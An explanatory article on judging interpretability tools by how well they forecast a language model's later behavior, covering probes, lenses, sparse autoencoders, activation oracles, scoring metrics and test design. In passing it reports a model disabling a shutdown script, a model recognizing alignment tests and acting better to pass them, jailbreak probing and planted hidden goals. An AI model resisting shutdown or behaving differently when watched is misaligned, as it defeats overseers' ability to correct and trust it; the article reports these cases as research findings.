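# Judging interpretability tools by how well they forecast a model's later behavior

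## What is being forecast, and with which tools

Interpretability research studies what a neural network has learned and why it behaves as it does, by examining the numbers inside the network as well as its outputs. For language models, the networks behind chatbots and AI agents, the field has produced tools that turn part of the model's internal state into something a person can read, such as a score, a word or a paragraph. Researchers mostly test these tools against categories that people have assigned to texts, for example by checking whether a tool reports anger when the text is labeled angry. They can instead test whether a tool's output helps anyone predict what the model will later write, choose or do.

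Prediction is already part of how the field defines its aim. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve some other practical goal, such as controlling the network.

### How a language model produces text

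A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token of its input into a long list of numbers and sends the lists through a stack of layers. Every layer adjusts every list in two steps. An attention step brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and then a small network, the MLP, transforms each list on its own. Both steps add their result to the list instead of overwriting it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write this as

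h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h_ℓ is the list after layer ℓ, and h′_ℓ is the list halfway through that layer, once attention has added its part. The list at one layer for one token is an activation. Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model that Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, use for most of their experiments, has 32 layers, and each of its activations holds 2,560 numbers.

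After the last layer, the model multiplies the activation at the newest token by a matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. Software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process for the next token. Attention uses only the current and earlier tokens, so the activation at the tenth token is unaffected by the eleventh, even when a researcher extracts it later from a saved transcript. This is why most forecasting experiments can use stored text without leaking the outcome.

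Because of the random draw, the same prompt can lead to different outputs. In *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks*, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues give the example of a model asked to name a random number between 1 and 100. From the same partial reasoning, it might answer 10, 37 or 86. A single run produces only one of these answers, so it can't show whether the model favors low numbers. The quantity to forecast is therefore a probability, which they estimate by running the model many times from the same point.

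Many current models write out a chain of thought before they answer, sometimes thousands of tokens long, in which they work through the problem. The text usually reads well, and *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) warns that this makes it tempting to mistake the written reasoning for the process that produced the answer. An agent's prompt also lists tools, each with a name and a description. The model uses a tool by writing a call in a fixed format, which other software intercepts and carries out. An agent's actions are therefore text too, and an interpretability tool that reads activations can in principle forecast them like any other text.

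### Five tools

The simplest tool is the probe, a small classifier that learns to predict some property from activations. A researcher collects activations, labels each one (for example, by whether the text was angry), and trains the classifier on the pairs. A linear probe multiplies each number in one activation by a weight and adds up the results, while an attention probe pools activations from many positions in the text. Barez and colleagues stress that a high score shows only that the information can be extracted, and the model's later layers may never use it.

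A lens turns a middle-layer activation into a guess at the model's output words. The logit lens applies the model's final matrix directly to the activation, skipping the remaining layers. The tuned lens first applies a correction, learned separately for each layer, that brings the guess closer to the model's eventual output. The newer Jacobian lens estimates which words the activation would, on average, make more likely at the current position or any later one.

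A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that splits an activation into features by rebuilding it from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Under that constraint, many features come to respond to one recognizable thing each. The SAE doesn't label its features, so a person or another language model writes a description of each one after looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

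An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers plain-language questions about them. Anthropic trained its oracles on a mixture of tasks: answering questions about how a model's hidden instructions would make it behave, answering yes/no questions adapted from seven existing classification tasks, and reproducing the text just before or just after the token that the activation came from. The training therefore included both labeled categories and a kind of forecasting. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) lists hallucination and vagueness as faults of these oracles. It also lists text inversion, which makes oracles hard to evaluate because an oracle may reconstruct the nearby text from the activation and then answer from that text, as any reader could.

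A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) describes activations in words without being asked a question. It consists of two models. The verbalizer writes a description of an activation, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the verbalizer when the reconstruction is close to the original. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents NLAs for three Claude models, which recover 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the activations. Their descriptions tend to get the theme of a text right but can get details wrong. For a text about a historical dynasty, a description might mention a king who does not appear in it.

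Some of these outputs are much closer to a forecast than others. A lens returns candidate words and a probe trained on past behavior returns a probability, so both can be scored directly against what the model later does. An NLA returns a paragraph that a person or another model must read and use to make a prediction, so the score also depends on the reader.

### The song and the volume control

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026), a study of how reasoning models come to call tools, gives the example of an agent that receives a request it cannot fulfil. The user types "play baby Shark", but the agent's only tool sets the playback volume.

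A labeled-dataset test measures whether a probe can detect, from the activations, that no suitable tool is available. This requires a set of correctly labeled requests. In *When2Call*, Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025) built a benchmark of 3,652 test questions, 1,295 of them labeled "unable to answer". They made the "unable to answer" questions by showing a language model a tool's description and asking it for a related question that the tool could not answer. The label follows from the question and the tool list, so it stays the same whatever the model under study does.

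A forecasting test takes its labels from the model's behavior. The researcher runs the model on the same requests, records whether it called the tool, and checks whether a reading taken beforehand predicted the result. Both tests can use the same activations and the same type of probe.

The two tests give different results when a model calls a tool that does not fit. Suppose a model receives a hundred requests like the one for the song, and it calls the volume control in forty cases and declines in sixty. A probe that perfectly detects "no suitable tool" returns the same result for all hundred. It gets a perfect score on the labeled dataset but does not help predict which forty requests will lead to a call.

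Ross and colleagues found models that behave like this when they ran their benchmark on open models from 2024. On questions that came with no tools, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct still rated a tool call above the other possible replies 67 percent of the time. The lowest rate among the existing models they tried was 9 percent, for xLAM 8x22B, which is specialized for tool use.

In the song case, the model, Qwen3-4B, sensibly replied that it could not play audio. Esakkiraja and colleagues had fitted their probe to what the model did on other requests, not to benchmark labels of what it should have done. The probe gave a tool call a probability of 0.16, so it correctly forecast that a call was unlikely. They then tried steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations to change what it does. When they steered the model toward tool calls, its reasoning on the same request ended in a call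 that set the volume to 100. The model could evidently make this unsuitable call, though it did not do so without steering.

To move a probe from one test to the other, researchers swap the labels and fit it again. Oracles and NLAs are harder to switch, since nobody trains a new one for each property. The test for them is whether the text they produce mentions what makes the model more likely to call or decline, and does so before the model has written its answer.

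### Four things a forecast can be about

The nearest target is the next token, which sometimes already determines the action. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies Qwen3-8B with its reasoning switched off. In that mode, a tool call always opens with a special marker, so the model's first token shows whether it is calling a tool. In the coding prompts selected for the study, changing a single verb in the request, such as "write" to "discuss", was enough to flip that token. With reasoning switched on, the first token only opens the chain of thought, so predicting it doesn't show whether the agent will call a tool.

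A forecast can also be about words the model will write later. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the opening line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and read the activation at the line break. The NLA's description of the activation repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, and the model then ended the second line with "rabbit". To check that the description wasn't just a good guess based on the word "carrot", they replaced the rabbit in it with a mouse, converted the edit into a change to the activation, and steered the model with it. When the steering was strong enough, the rhyme changed about half the time, most often to "mouse" or "house".

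A forecast can also target the final answer or action, which may come hundreds of tokens later, after much back-and-forth. In the song example, this is whether the model calls the volume control. Ivanova and colleagues use other outcomes of this type. One of their tasks is to predict whether a model will stop reasoning within the next hundred tokens. In another, Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, has a command for deleting itself, and a user keeps telling it that its answers are wrong. The task is to predict whether it will use the command in its next reply.

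Readers can easily mistake a prediction of a model's upcoming words for a prediction of its final action. In its reasoning about the song, Qwen3-4B named the volume function several times while explaining why the function wouldn't help. A tool that detected the function's name just before one of those mentions would have correctly predicted the next word, but it would have been a mistake to infer that the model was going to call the function.

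Han and colleagues measured how large this confusion can be. They gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers, which the model discusses by name before settling on one. They took activations from the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate, at a point where the right one had not yet come up, and trained two probes of the same design on them. The probe trained to predict the candidate about to appear was right 96.6 percent of the time, against a baseline of 23.4 percent. The probe trained to predict the final answer was right 22.1 percent of the time, barely above its baseline of 18.6 percent. But one token before the model wrote its answer in the conclusion, the final-answer probe reached 85.7 percent. A researcher who tested it only there might well have concluded that it reads the model's decision. This pattern does not always hold. In an experiment with another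 model, multiple-choice exam questions and a probe that pools over the whole chain of thought, the final answer was the easier of the two to predict, and Han and colleagues could not establish which of these changes reversed the order.

The last target is behavior on an input that nobody has tried yet. For example, would the agent still decline if the user wrote "play baby Shark, loud", or if the list also included a function for pausing playback? *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior in the Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tests forecasters on questions like these, where they must predict how an edit to the prompt changes what the model does. Because the activations come from one run and the outcome from another, detecting a decision the model is about to write is not enough. The tool has to reveal what the decision depends on, which is closer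 to what people ordinarily mean by an explanation.

### Forecasting an output and forecasting whether it is right

All four targets concern what the model does, not whether it is correct. Many probes that seem to forecast behavior actually forecast correctness. In the song example, "the agent will call the volume control" and "the agent will get this one wrong" are different predictions, even if both would come true for this request. If the agent instead declined and then invented a link to the song, only the second would be true. Checking the first requires only the transcript, while checking the second also requires a standard for what counts as right.

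*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows a large gap between when models need tools and when they call them. Six models attempted a set of tasks without tools, and each task a model failed was labeled as needing a tool for that model. A linear probe on the activation at the end of the prompt then predicted these labels with an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.96. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) The probe forecasts whether the model's unaided answer would be correct. It does not forecast tool calls, because the models called tools all the time, whether or not they needed them. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks, most of which models can solve without help.

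When a model is nearly always right, it is hard to tell whether a probe predicts the model's answer or the correct one. Qwen3.5-4B solved 98.7 percent of the puzzles that Han and colleagues gave it, and they analyzed only the runs with correct answers. A probe that computed the puzzle's solution would therefore score exactly as well on their data as one that detected the model's own choice. Distinguishing the two requires runs in which the model errs.

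## Arguments for and against forecasting as the test of a tool

The argument for scoring interpretability tools by their forecasts has three premises:

1. Labels that people assign to a text describe the text. They do not show what the model does with it.
2. What the model later writes or does can serve as the label instead, and needs no human annotator.
3. A tool that has found something real about a model should make that model's behavior easier to predict.

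Different researchers have defended parts of this argument, mostly in position papers and blog posts from 2025 and 2026. None proposes forecasting as the only test.

### Where the premises come from

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team trained probes on dangerous requests to Google's Gemma 2 that included jailbreaks, text meant to get around the model's safety training. They labeled each prompt by what the user wanted, so the label was "harmful" whether Gemma refused or complied. As in the song example, a probe can get a perfect score on such labels without predicting which requests Gemma will fulfil.

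Labels can also be ambiguous about what a tool has found. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a model that translates English into Spanish, where "the doctor" has to be either masculine or feminine. In its toy training data, all doctors are men and all men are doctors. One neuron makes the model choose the masculine form, but no example from that data can show whether the neuron detects doctors or men. The two readings predict different translations of a sentence about a female doctor, so that sentence can distinguish them.

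Taking labels from the model's output takes little human effort, since software can run the model thousands of times and record what happens. It works best when the outcome has a fixed form, such as a tool call or a multiple-choice letter. Deciding whether a reply counts as a refusal or a lie requires judgment, and if researchers leave that to another language model, the labels are no more objective than that model's judgments.

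The idea that real findings should improve predictions comes from ordinary scientific practice. In machine learning, "prediction" usually means a model's output, but Lee and colleagues use the word in the scientific sense, where a hypothesis about a mechanism implies what should happen under stated conditions and the outcome counts for or against it. They want interpretability claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They rated four families of methods on these standards, and none met all three. On prediction, probes and SAEs got a "maybe", while attention maps and concept bottleneck models (which route a decision through expert-specified concepts) failed.

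Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind came to a similar view after disappointment with its own research. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) recommends that researchers check their progress on a proxy task, an objective task that tracks some larger safety goal. Testing a falsifiable prediction from a hypothesis is enough. Proxy tasks, the post notes, are very close to what the researcher Sam Marks calls downstream applications, meaning tasks whose goals don't mention interpretability. For example, "predict whether the agent will call the volume control" qualifies, but "find the features for tool use" does not. The reasoning behind Marks's idea is that an illusory finding should fail when someone tries to use it, so a finding that lets researchers beat every other method on such a task, even a toy one, is less likely to be an illusion. Nanda's team adds that a true finding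 may still be unimportant, so it wants each task to serve a larger goal.

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter test, which is whether the insights from interpretability research lead people to make decisions outside the field that they would not have made otherwise. Some forecasts pass this test. If a model's internal state shows that it is likely to get a question wrong, an operator can send the question to a better model. But a correct forecast of which synonym the model will choose probably wouldn't affect any decision. The paper also objects to comparing interpretability methods only with one another, which it calls "grading on a curve", instead of with standard techniques such as prompting and fine-tuning. For a forecast, the equivalent comparison is with a predictor that reads the same text but doesn't see the activations.

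### What labeled datasets have shown about sparse autoencoders

Labeled-dataset tests have a better record than this argument might suggest, since they produced clear results on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), one of the field's most popular tools.

Researchers have often judged sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by how well they rebuild activations from a few features. Nanda's team now thinks that relying on this measure badly slowed its work in 2024, because it was unclear what a somewhat smaller reconstruction error meant for anything else. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows that the measure can be misleading. On synthetic data with known features, three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of them while explaining about 71 percent of the variance.

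Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, looked for a benefit of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) beyond reconstructing activations. They collected 113 yes/no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball, and took Gemma 2 9B's activation at the last token of each text. To build the SAE probes, they ran this activation through an SAE, kept the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between the two classes, and fitted a simple classifier to those features. They compared these probes with five standard methods that used the raw activation.

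Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAE probes help someone who can already choose among other methods. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation data and recorded its AUROC on separate test data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. With plenty of balanced data, SAE probes were selected on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly when they were available. The researchers then tried harder conditions, where they expected a small set of readable features to help. They cut the training data to as few as two examples and, separately, made one class rare, but SAE probes didn't raise the average in either case. When they flipped up to half of the training labels, an SAE probe again showed no advantage over ordinary logistic regression. On eight datasets with altered test inputs, such as text in another language or cartoon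 characters in place of historical figures, SAE probes often did worse.

*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a companion post, reports that the team repeatedly saw promising SAE results lose their advantage after it worked hard to improve the baseline.

Smith and colleagues got a similar result with harmful requests. They trained probes on some jailbreaks and tested them on others, and included harmless prompts that looked dangerous, such as a request to repeat an alarming text in capital letters. A linear probe on the raw activations was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. With about 20 features, it fitted the training data and handled familiar test prompts, but was distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Further training of the SAE on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The team then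 gave SAE research lower priority. Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both studies, so the two results are not fully independent.

Researchers dispute whether this was a fair test. It assumed that a probe restricted to a few meaningful features would learn fewer accidental patterns and so generalize better to new inputs. Smith and colleagues write that they became less confident in this assumption. If it is wrong, an SAE that decomposed activations perfectly could still lose. They also acknowledge that Gemma might not represent harmful intent as a single concept. In that case, the SAE could be working as intended, while the linear probe combines many other concepts into a good detector. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, add that an SAE's version of an activation contains less information than the original, so a classifier that uses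 it starts at a disadvantage.

Forecasting would settle only part of this dispute. Researchers could relabel the same prompts by whether Gemma complied, and then it would no longer matter whether harmful intent is a category that only people use. But the linear probe would still learn its direction from the labels, while the SAE's features would still be formed without them, so the SAE could forecast worse than the probe for the same reason it did worse in this comparison.

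### Testing causes directly

Researchers can also score a tool by changing the model's activations at the locations the tool identifies and checking whether the output changes as it should. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which works this way.

One of its tasks is two-digit addition. A person adding 17 and 25 by hand carries a one, and the benchmark starts from the hypothesis that language models do the same. Suppose a tool identifies two features as the place where the model stores the carry. The researcher runs the model on 30 + 47, which needs no carry, and copies the values of those two features into a run on 17 + 25. If the tool is right, the model should now leave out the carry and answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the share of input pairs (b, c) for which

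H_{X←c}(b) = N_{Π←c}(b)

Here H is the hypothesized algorithm, X is its carry, N is the network and Π is the set of features supposed to represent the carry. H and N both run on input b, with X and Π fixed at their values from input c.

The best method overall was distributed alignment search, which uses the hypothesized algorithm as supervision to learn its directions. For the carry in Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 54 percent averaged over layers and 65 percent at its best layer, compared with 38 and 55 percent for SAE features and 47 and 58 percent for the untransformed activation values. Across the benchmark, SAE features were no better than the untransformed values, which is consistent with the results from labeled datasets.

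A low score is hard to interpret, though, because either the tool missed the carry or the model doesn't add by carrying. The same supervised method reached 99 percent at its best layer in Llama on easy multiple-choice science questions, where the hypothesis was only that the model stores its chosen answer somewhere.

The other half of MIB tests circuits, which are subsets of a model's components and connections that supposedly do the work in some task. Mueller and colleagues replace everything outside the circuit with values from a different input and measure how much of the original behavior survives:

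f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the gap between the model's scores for two competing answers, C is the circuit, N is the full model and ∅ is the model with every component replaced. A value of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the full model's gap. They compute f for circuits of many sizes and take the area between the resulting curve and 1, so that 0 is a perfect result. For arithmetic in Llama, circuits picked at random scored 0.75, while a method that estimates the effect of each connection from gradients scored 0.00 after rounding. On the harder science questions, the same method scored 0.22.

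MIB tests causal claims, which neither labels nor ordinary forecasts can establish. Like forecasting, it tests predictions, in this case about what a model will output after an intervention. But it requires matched pairs of inputs and, for variables like the carry in addition, a guess at the model's algorithm. In the half of the benchmark that covers such variables, Mueller and colleagues also discard examples that the model gets wrong. Nobody has a comparable algorithm for an agent that decides whether to call a tool after several hundred tokens of reasoning. Forecasting doesn't need one, so researchers can already use it on such agents.

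### What a successful forecast proves

The purpose of the forecast is to test the tool, much as an examiner asks questions whose answers are already known. The forecast is usually not needed to learn what the model will do, because anyone can run the model and look. In most experiments, the researcher runs it anyway to get the labels.

Running the model can also mislead. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behavior fell to zero. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the model had become much better at recognizing tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. When researchers steered the model away from recognizing tests, the rate rose to about 8 percent. The steering direction might have caused the bad behavior by including concepts related to misalignment, though the post treats this as unlikely.

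In other cases, running the model and reading its output is enough to predict its behavior, so an interpretability tool has to do better than a careful reader with the same transcript. Nanda's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro, while working through a list of math problems, sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down. The team read the chain of thought and suspected that the model was confused about which instruction took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown did, the model always complied. They had predicted its behavior correctly without using activations.

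A forecaster can also succeed without understanding the model. In the translation example from Lee and colleagues, a researcher who thinks the neuron detects doctors and one who thinks it detects men will forecast equally well on every sentence in the training data. Forecasts distinguish between explanations only on inputs where the explanations disagree, which is one reason to ask whether an explanation helps people predict what the model does when the prompt changes. Even on new inputs, a probe may keep predicting well for reasons nobody can state, in which case the test shows that the probe is reliable but doesn't provide an explanation.

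Evidence also suggests that the features that best predict a behavior may not be the ones that control it. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) call this the "predict/control discrepancy", a term from Wattenberg and Viégas. They used lenses, SAEs and probes to steer four models on 210 open-ended prompts, such as a line that introduces a haiku, and measured whether strengthening a feature for a topic made the model write about that topic. On simple, concrete topics, lenses did better than SAEs and probes. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that probes had learned accidental correlations and that many SAE features had wrong descriptions. Steering also tended to make the text less coherent, and asking for the topic in the prompt worked better than steering.

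Whether accurate forecasts are enough to validate a tool depends on its purpose. A monitor that warns of harmful actions is useful if its warnings are accurate, even if the signal it reads doesn't cause those actions. If a tool is supposed to explain the actions, researchers also need to intervene on the signal to test whether it causes them.

### What the test would encourage

Once a field adopts a score, people build tools to raise it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* warns of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss strategic deception. Forecasting has the same problem. Anthropic trains its activation oracles partly to reproduce the text that follows a token, so a test of predicting the next few words would favor them because they were trained on that task. Changing the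 test regularly helps, and this is easier when labels come from the model's behavior, since a new model or new prompts produce new labels without annotators. It also helps to keep a test set private, as MIB does with one of its sets.

Peng and colleagues think that many tests, including the SAE probing studies, reward the wrong skill, because the researcher names a concept in advance and the tool must detect it or steer toward it. They argue that SAEs are better at finding concepts nobody had thought to name, such as the features of a headline that predict how many readers engage with it. A forecasting test with a fixed target has the same limitation. If the question is whether the agent will call the volume control, a tool gets no credit for revealing some other behavior nobody was looking for. In a companion post, Google DeepMind's team also describes interpretability as good at unexpected,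 qualitative insights and weak at completeness and precision.

Researchers can still use forecasting to test a discovery once they have made it. In the headline case, the discovered concept has to predict engagement on headlines that were not used to find it. Scoring the search itself is harder, but Marks and colleagues have come close. They fine-tuned a model to have a hidden goal and had other researchers, who did not know the goal, try to find it. Nanda's team praises the experiment but notes that these researchers had a dataset in which a small fraction of the documents revealed the goal, so some successful methods amounted to a sophisticated text search.

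The broadest objection is to setting any target at all. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025), a reply to Nanda's team, compares the field to glassmaking in Venice around 1600. Glassmakers there made spectacles, which were useful, and the city's senators valued Galileo's telescope because it showed distant ships hours before the naked eye could. Galileo then pointed it at the sky, though there was no practical reason to look there, and found the moons of Jupiter. A commenter on the DeepMind post similarly argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have said in advance how their theories would change the world.

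These are good arguments against demanding practical results early. They are weaker against forecasting, which requires only that a finding imply something checkable about the model. Newton's mechanics would have passed that test long before anyone used it to build anything. Nanda's team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but wants them to stop after a set period, often two weeks, and try to show that their findings hold up on some task. Orgad and colleagues also say they do not disagree with Bau, since they want to track practical use without requiring it of every project.

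### Which premises experiments can check

Experiments can check most of this argument. Researchers can test whether human labels are a poor guide to what a model does by scoring the same tools against human labels and against labels taken from the model's later behavior. If the tools rank in the same order, the easier test, which uses human labels, is enough. If SAEs, oracles and probes change rank when the labels come from behavior, then human-labeled datasets have been measuring something other than how well a tool forecasts behavior.

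The premise that real findings improve predictions is harder to check, because checking it requires knowing what is inside the model. Two of the studies above suggest a way to know this. Mueller and colleagues trained a small model to contain a known circuit, so they could measure directly how well each method recovered it. The best method reached an AUROC of 0.81. Marks and colleagues planted a goal in a model. In either case, researchers could test whether the tools that recover more of what was planted also forecast the model's behavior better. If they don't, a forecasting score is a poor measure of how much a tool has found.

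Experiments can test whether activations improve on predictions made from the text alone, and whether the features that predict behavior also control it. The answers may differ from one behavior to the next. But experiments can't determine whether prediction is the purpose of interpretability. Bau ranks improving human understanding above detecting deception, while Nanda's team puts preparing for very capable AI first. They could agree on every measurement and still choose different tools.

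## How a forecasting test is built and what can spoil it

Mistakes in building a forecasting test can give a worthless tool a high score or a good tool a low one. Take the agent from the song example, and suppose a researcher wants to know whether a probe can forecast when it will call its volume control for requests that the tool cannot fulfil. (All numbers for this agent are invented.)

### From a behavior to a set of labels

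The researcher first needs a behavior that software can recognize and that the agent shows only some of the time, such as calling the volume control. The behavior should also be predictable, though researchers may not know beforehand whether it is. Ivanova and colleagues built a testbed of nine tasks, including one on whether a chain of thought leads to an answer that the model rarely gives. They aren't sure that the activations contain any sign of the outcome.

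The researcher next chooses when to read the activation, which here is at the last token of the prompt, before the agent starts to reason. Later readings usually make the forecast easier but less informative, because the text increasingly reveals the outcome. When Ivanova and colleagues tested whether tools could predict that Qwen3-32B was about to stop reasoning, they used positive examples in which the stop came 20 to 60 tokens after the measurement. The lower limit excluded cases where the model was already stopping.

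The researcher runs the agent from the chosen point 50 times on each of 300 test requests. The agent calls the volume control in 47 runs for "play baby Shark, loud", 21 for "skip this song" and 2 for "who sings this?", so the call rates are 0.94, 0.42 and 0.04. With 50 runs per request, the 0.42 rate has a standard error of about 0.07.

To get yes/no labels, the researcher sets two thresholds. A request counts as "yes" if the agent calls the tool in at least 45 of the 50 runs and as "no" if it does so in at most 5. Suppose this gives 20 "yes" requests and 180 "no" requests, and the researcher discards the other 100, including "skip this song". Ivanova and colleagues also required 45 of 50 runs to agree in the task about the end of reasoning. For Gemma's self-deletion, they ran the next turn 30 times and set the thresholds at 80 and 20 percent. Discarding mixed cases makes the labels reliable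 but the test easier than real use, which includes many such cases.

Resampling takes a lot of compute, so researchers often reserve it for the data they use to evaluate tools. In the task about the end of reasoning, Ivanova and colleagues labeled 46,160 training examples from single runs but resampled only 58 test examples.

The researcher also needs separate requests for training the probe and for validation, which means choosing settings such as the layer and the cutoff above which a score counts as "yes". All the data from one prompt has to stay on the same side of the split. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, trained probes on activations from every token of a chain of thought. Activations from the same chain are strongly correlated, so a random split would have put near-copies of the training data in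 the test set. To avoid this, they divided the questions into five groups and scored each group with a probe trained on the other four.

Once the researcher has chosen a cutoff on the validation data, it has to stay fixed. Ivanova and colleagues tried 99 cutoffs between 0.01 and 0.99 on validation data, kept the best one and did not adjust it on the test data. (Conformal prediction, a related technique, uses held-out data to choose a cutoff that keeps the error rate below a set level.)

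### Scoring the forecasts

Suppose the probe correctly predicts a call for 16 of the 20 requests that lead to one, and correctly predicts no call for 144 of the 180 that don't. Its accuracy, the share of all forecasts that are right, is 160/200, or 80 percent. A predictor that always predicts no call is right 180 times out of 200, so its accuracy is 90 percent, even though it misses all 20 calls.

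The true-positive rate is the share of "yes" cases that a predictor gets right, and the true-negative rate is the same for "no" cases. Multiplying the two gives a score that doesn't reward always answering "no". The probe scores 16/20 × 144/180 = 0.64, while the constant "no" scores 0 × 1 = 0. Someone who ignores the requests and says "yes" at random with probability q scores q(1 − q) on average. The chance level is the maximum of this average, 0.25, which a coin flip reaches.

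| Predictor | "Yes" cases right (of 20) | "No" cases right (of 180) | Accuracy | Product of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 0 | 180 | 90% | 0 |
| Text only | 14 | 135 | 74.5% | 0.525 |
| Probe only | 16 | 144 | 80% | 0.64 |
| Text and probe | 17 | 144 | 80.5% | 0.68 |

Constant answers are a problem in practice. Ivanova and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to read part of a model's reasoning and judge whether the model would stop soon. One version of this monitor answered "yes" 97 percent of the time and another did so every time, though only half of the cases were positive. The researchers report g-mean², the true positive rate multiplied by the true negative rate, instead of the more common F1 score because F1 ignores true negatives.

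*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) uses a variant for experiments that plant a cue in the prompt and ask a monitor whether the cue influenced the answer. It measures the true-negative rate separately on prompts with and without the cue, then takes the geometric mean of the two, so a monitor can't score well just by flagging nothing when there is no cue.

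AUROC needs no cutoff. It is the share of pairs, each made of one "yes" request and one "no" request, in which the tool gives the "yes" request the higher score, with ties counting as half. The 20 "yes" requests and 180 "no" requests form 3,600 pairs, so if the probe ranks 3,096 of them correctly, its AUROC is 0.86. The constant "no" gives every request the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5. AUROC can show that a tool separates the two groups well even when its cutoff is badly placed. Bauer and colleagues found that activation oracles built on Qwen models often answer "No" whatever the question. On a task about detecting flattery of the user, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50, but its AUROC was 0.83 when they compared the scores it gave to "Yes" and "No".

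None of these measures directly shows how many alarms are false. In the example, the probe flags 52 requests, 36 of them wrongly. An operator who has to check every alarm would care more about those false alarms than about the AUROC.

For forecasts given as probabilities, the Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the behavior occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If the probe forecasts 0.80 for "play baby Shark, loud", its score over the 50 runs is

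(47 × 0.2² + 3 × 0.8²) / 50 = 0.076

Even the ideal forecast of 0.94 would score 0.056, because the agent's choice is partly random. The Brier score can also use the 100 mixed requests that the thresholds excluded, since 0.42 is an excellent forecast for "skip this song". But when an event is rare, it makes a constant forecast look better than it is. Forecasting zero for all 200 labeled requests would score roughly 0.1, which seems good until it is compared with a better forecaster's score.

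Uplift is a predictor's score with the tool minus its score without it. In the table, a classifier that reads only the text of the request scores 0.525. When it also receives the probe's output, it scores 0.68, so the uplift is 0.155. The classifier with the probe correctly predicts three more calls and raises nine fewer false alarms. With only 20 positive requests, this gain could be luck. To check, the researcher can use the bootstrap, which draws many new test sets from the old one with replacement, and see how often the gain disappears.

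### What activations can add to the text

A model computes its activations from the text in front of it. They therefore cannot contain more information about what it will write than the full text does. If X is the text, H an activation computed from it and Y the later output, the data processing inequality states that

I(Y; H) ≤ I(Y; X)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. The reason is simple: anyone who can forecast Y from H could also start with X, compute H and make the same forecast. The random draw of tokens doesn't change this, because it happens after the measurement.

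In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues applied this limit to BERT, an early language model, and to grammatical labels such as "noun" and "verb". They proved that BERT's activations contain no more information about these labels than the sentence itself does. They concluded that probing for grammar might not be well founded, and that the field needed a formal definition of how easily information can be extracted.

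Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had just proposed one. They imagine someone intercepting an opponent's encrypted messages. In the standard theory, the messages reveal the opponent's plans, since unlimited computation could decrypt them. In practice, they are useless without the key. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a set V of predictors that an observer is able to use:

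I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average loss any predictor in V can reach when it sees X, and H_V(Y | ∅) is the lowest any predictor in V can reach without X. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to what happened.

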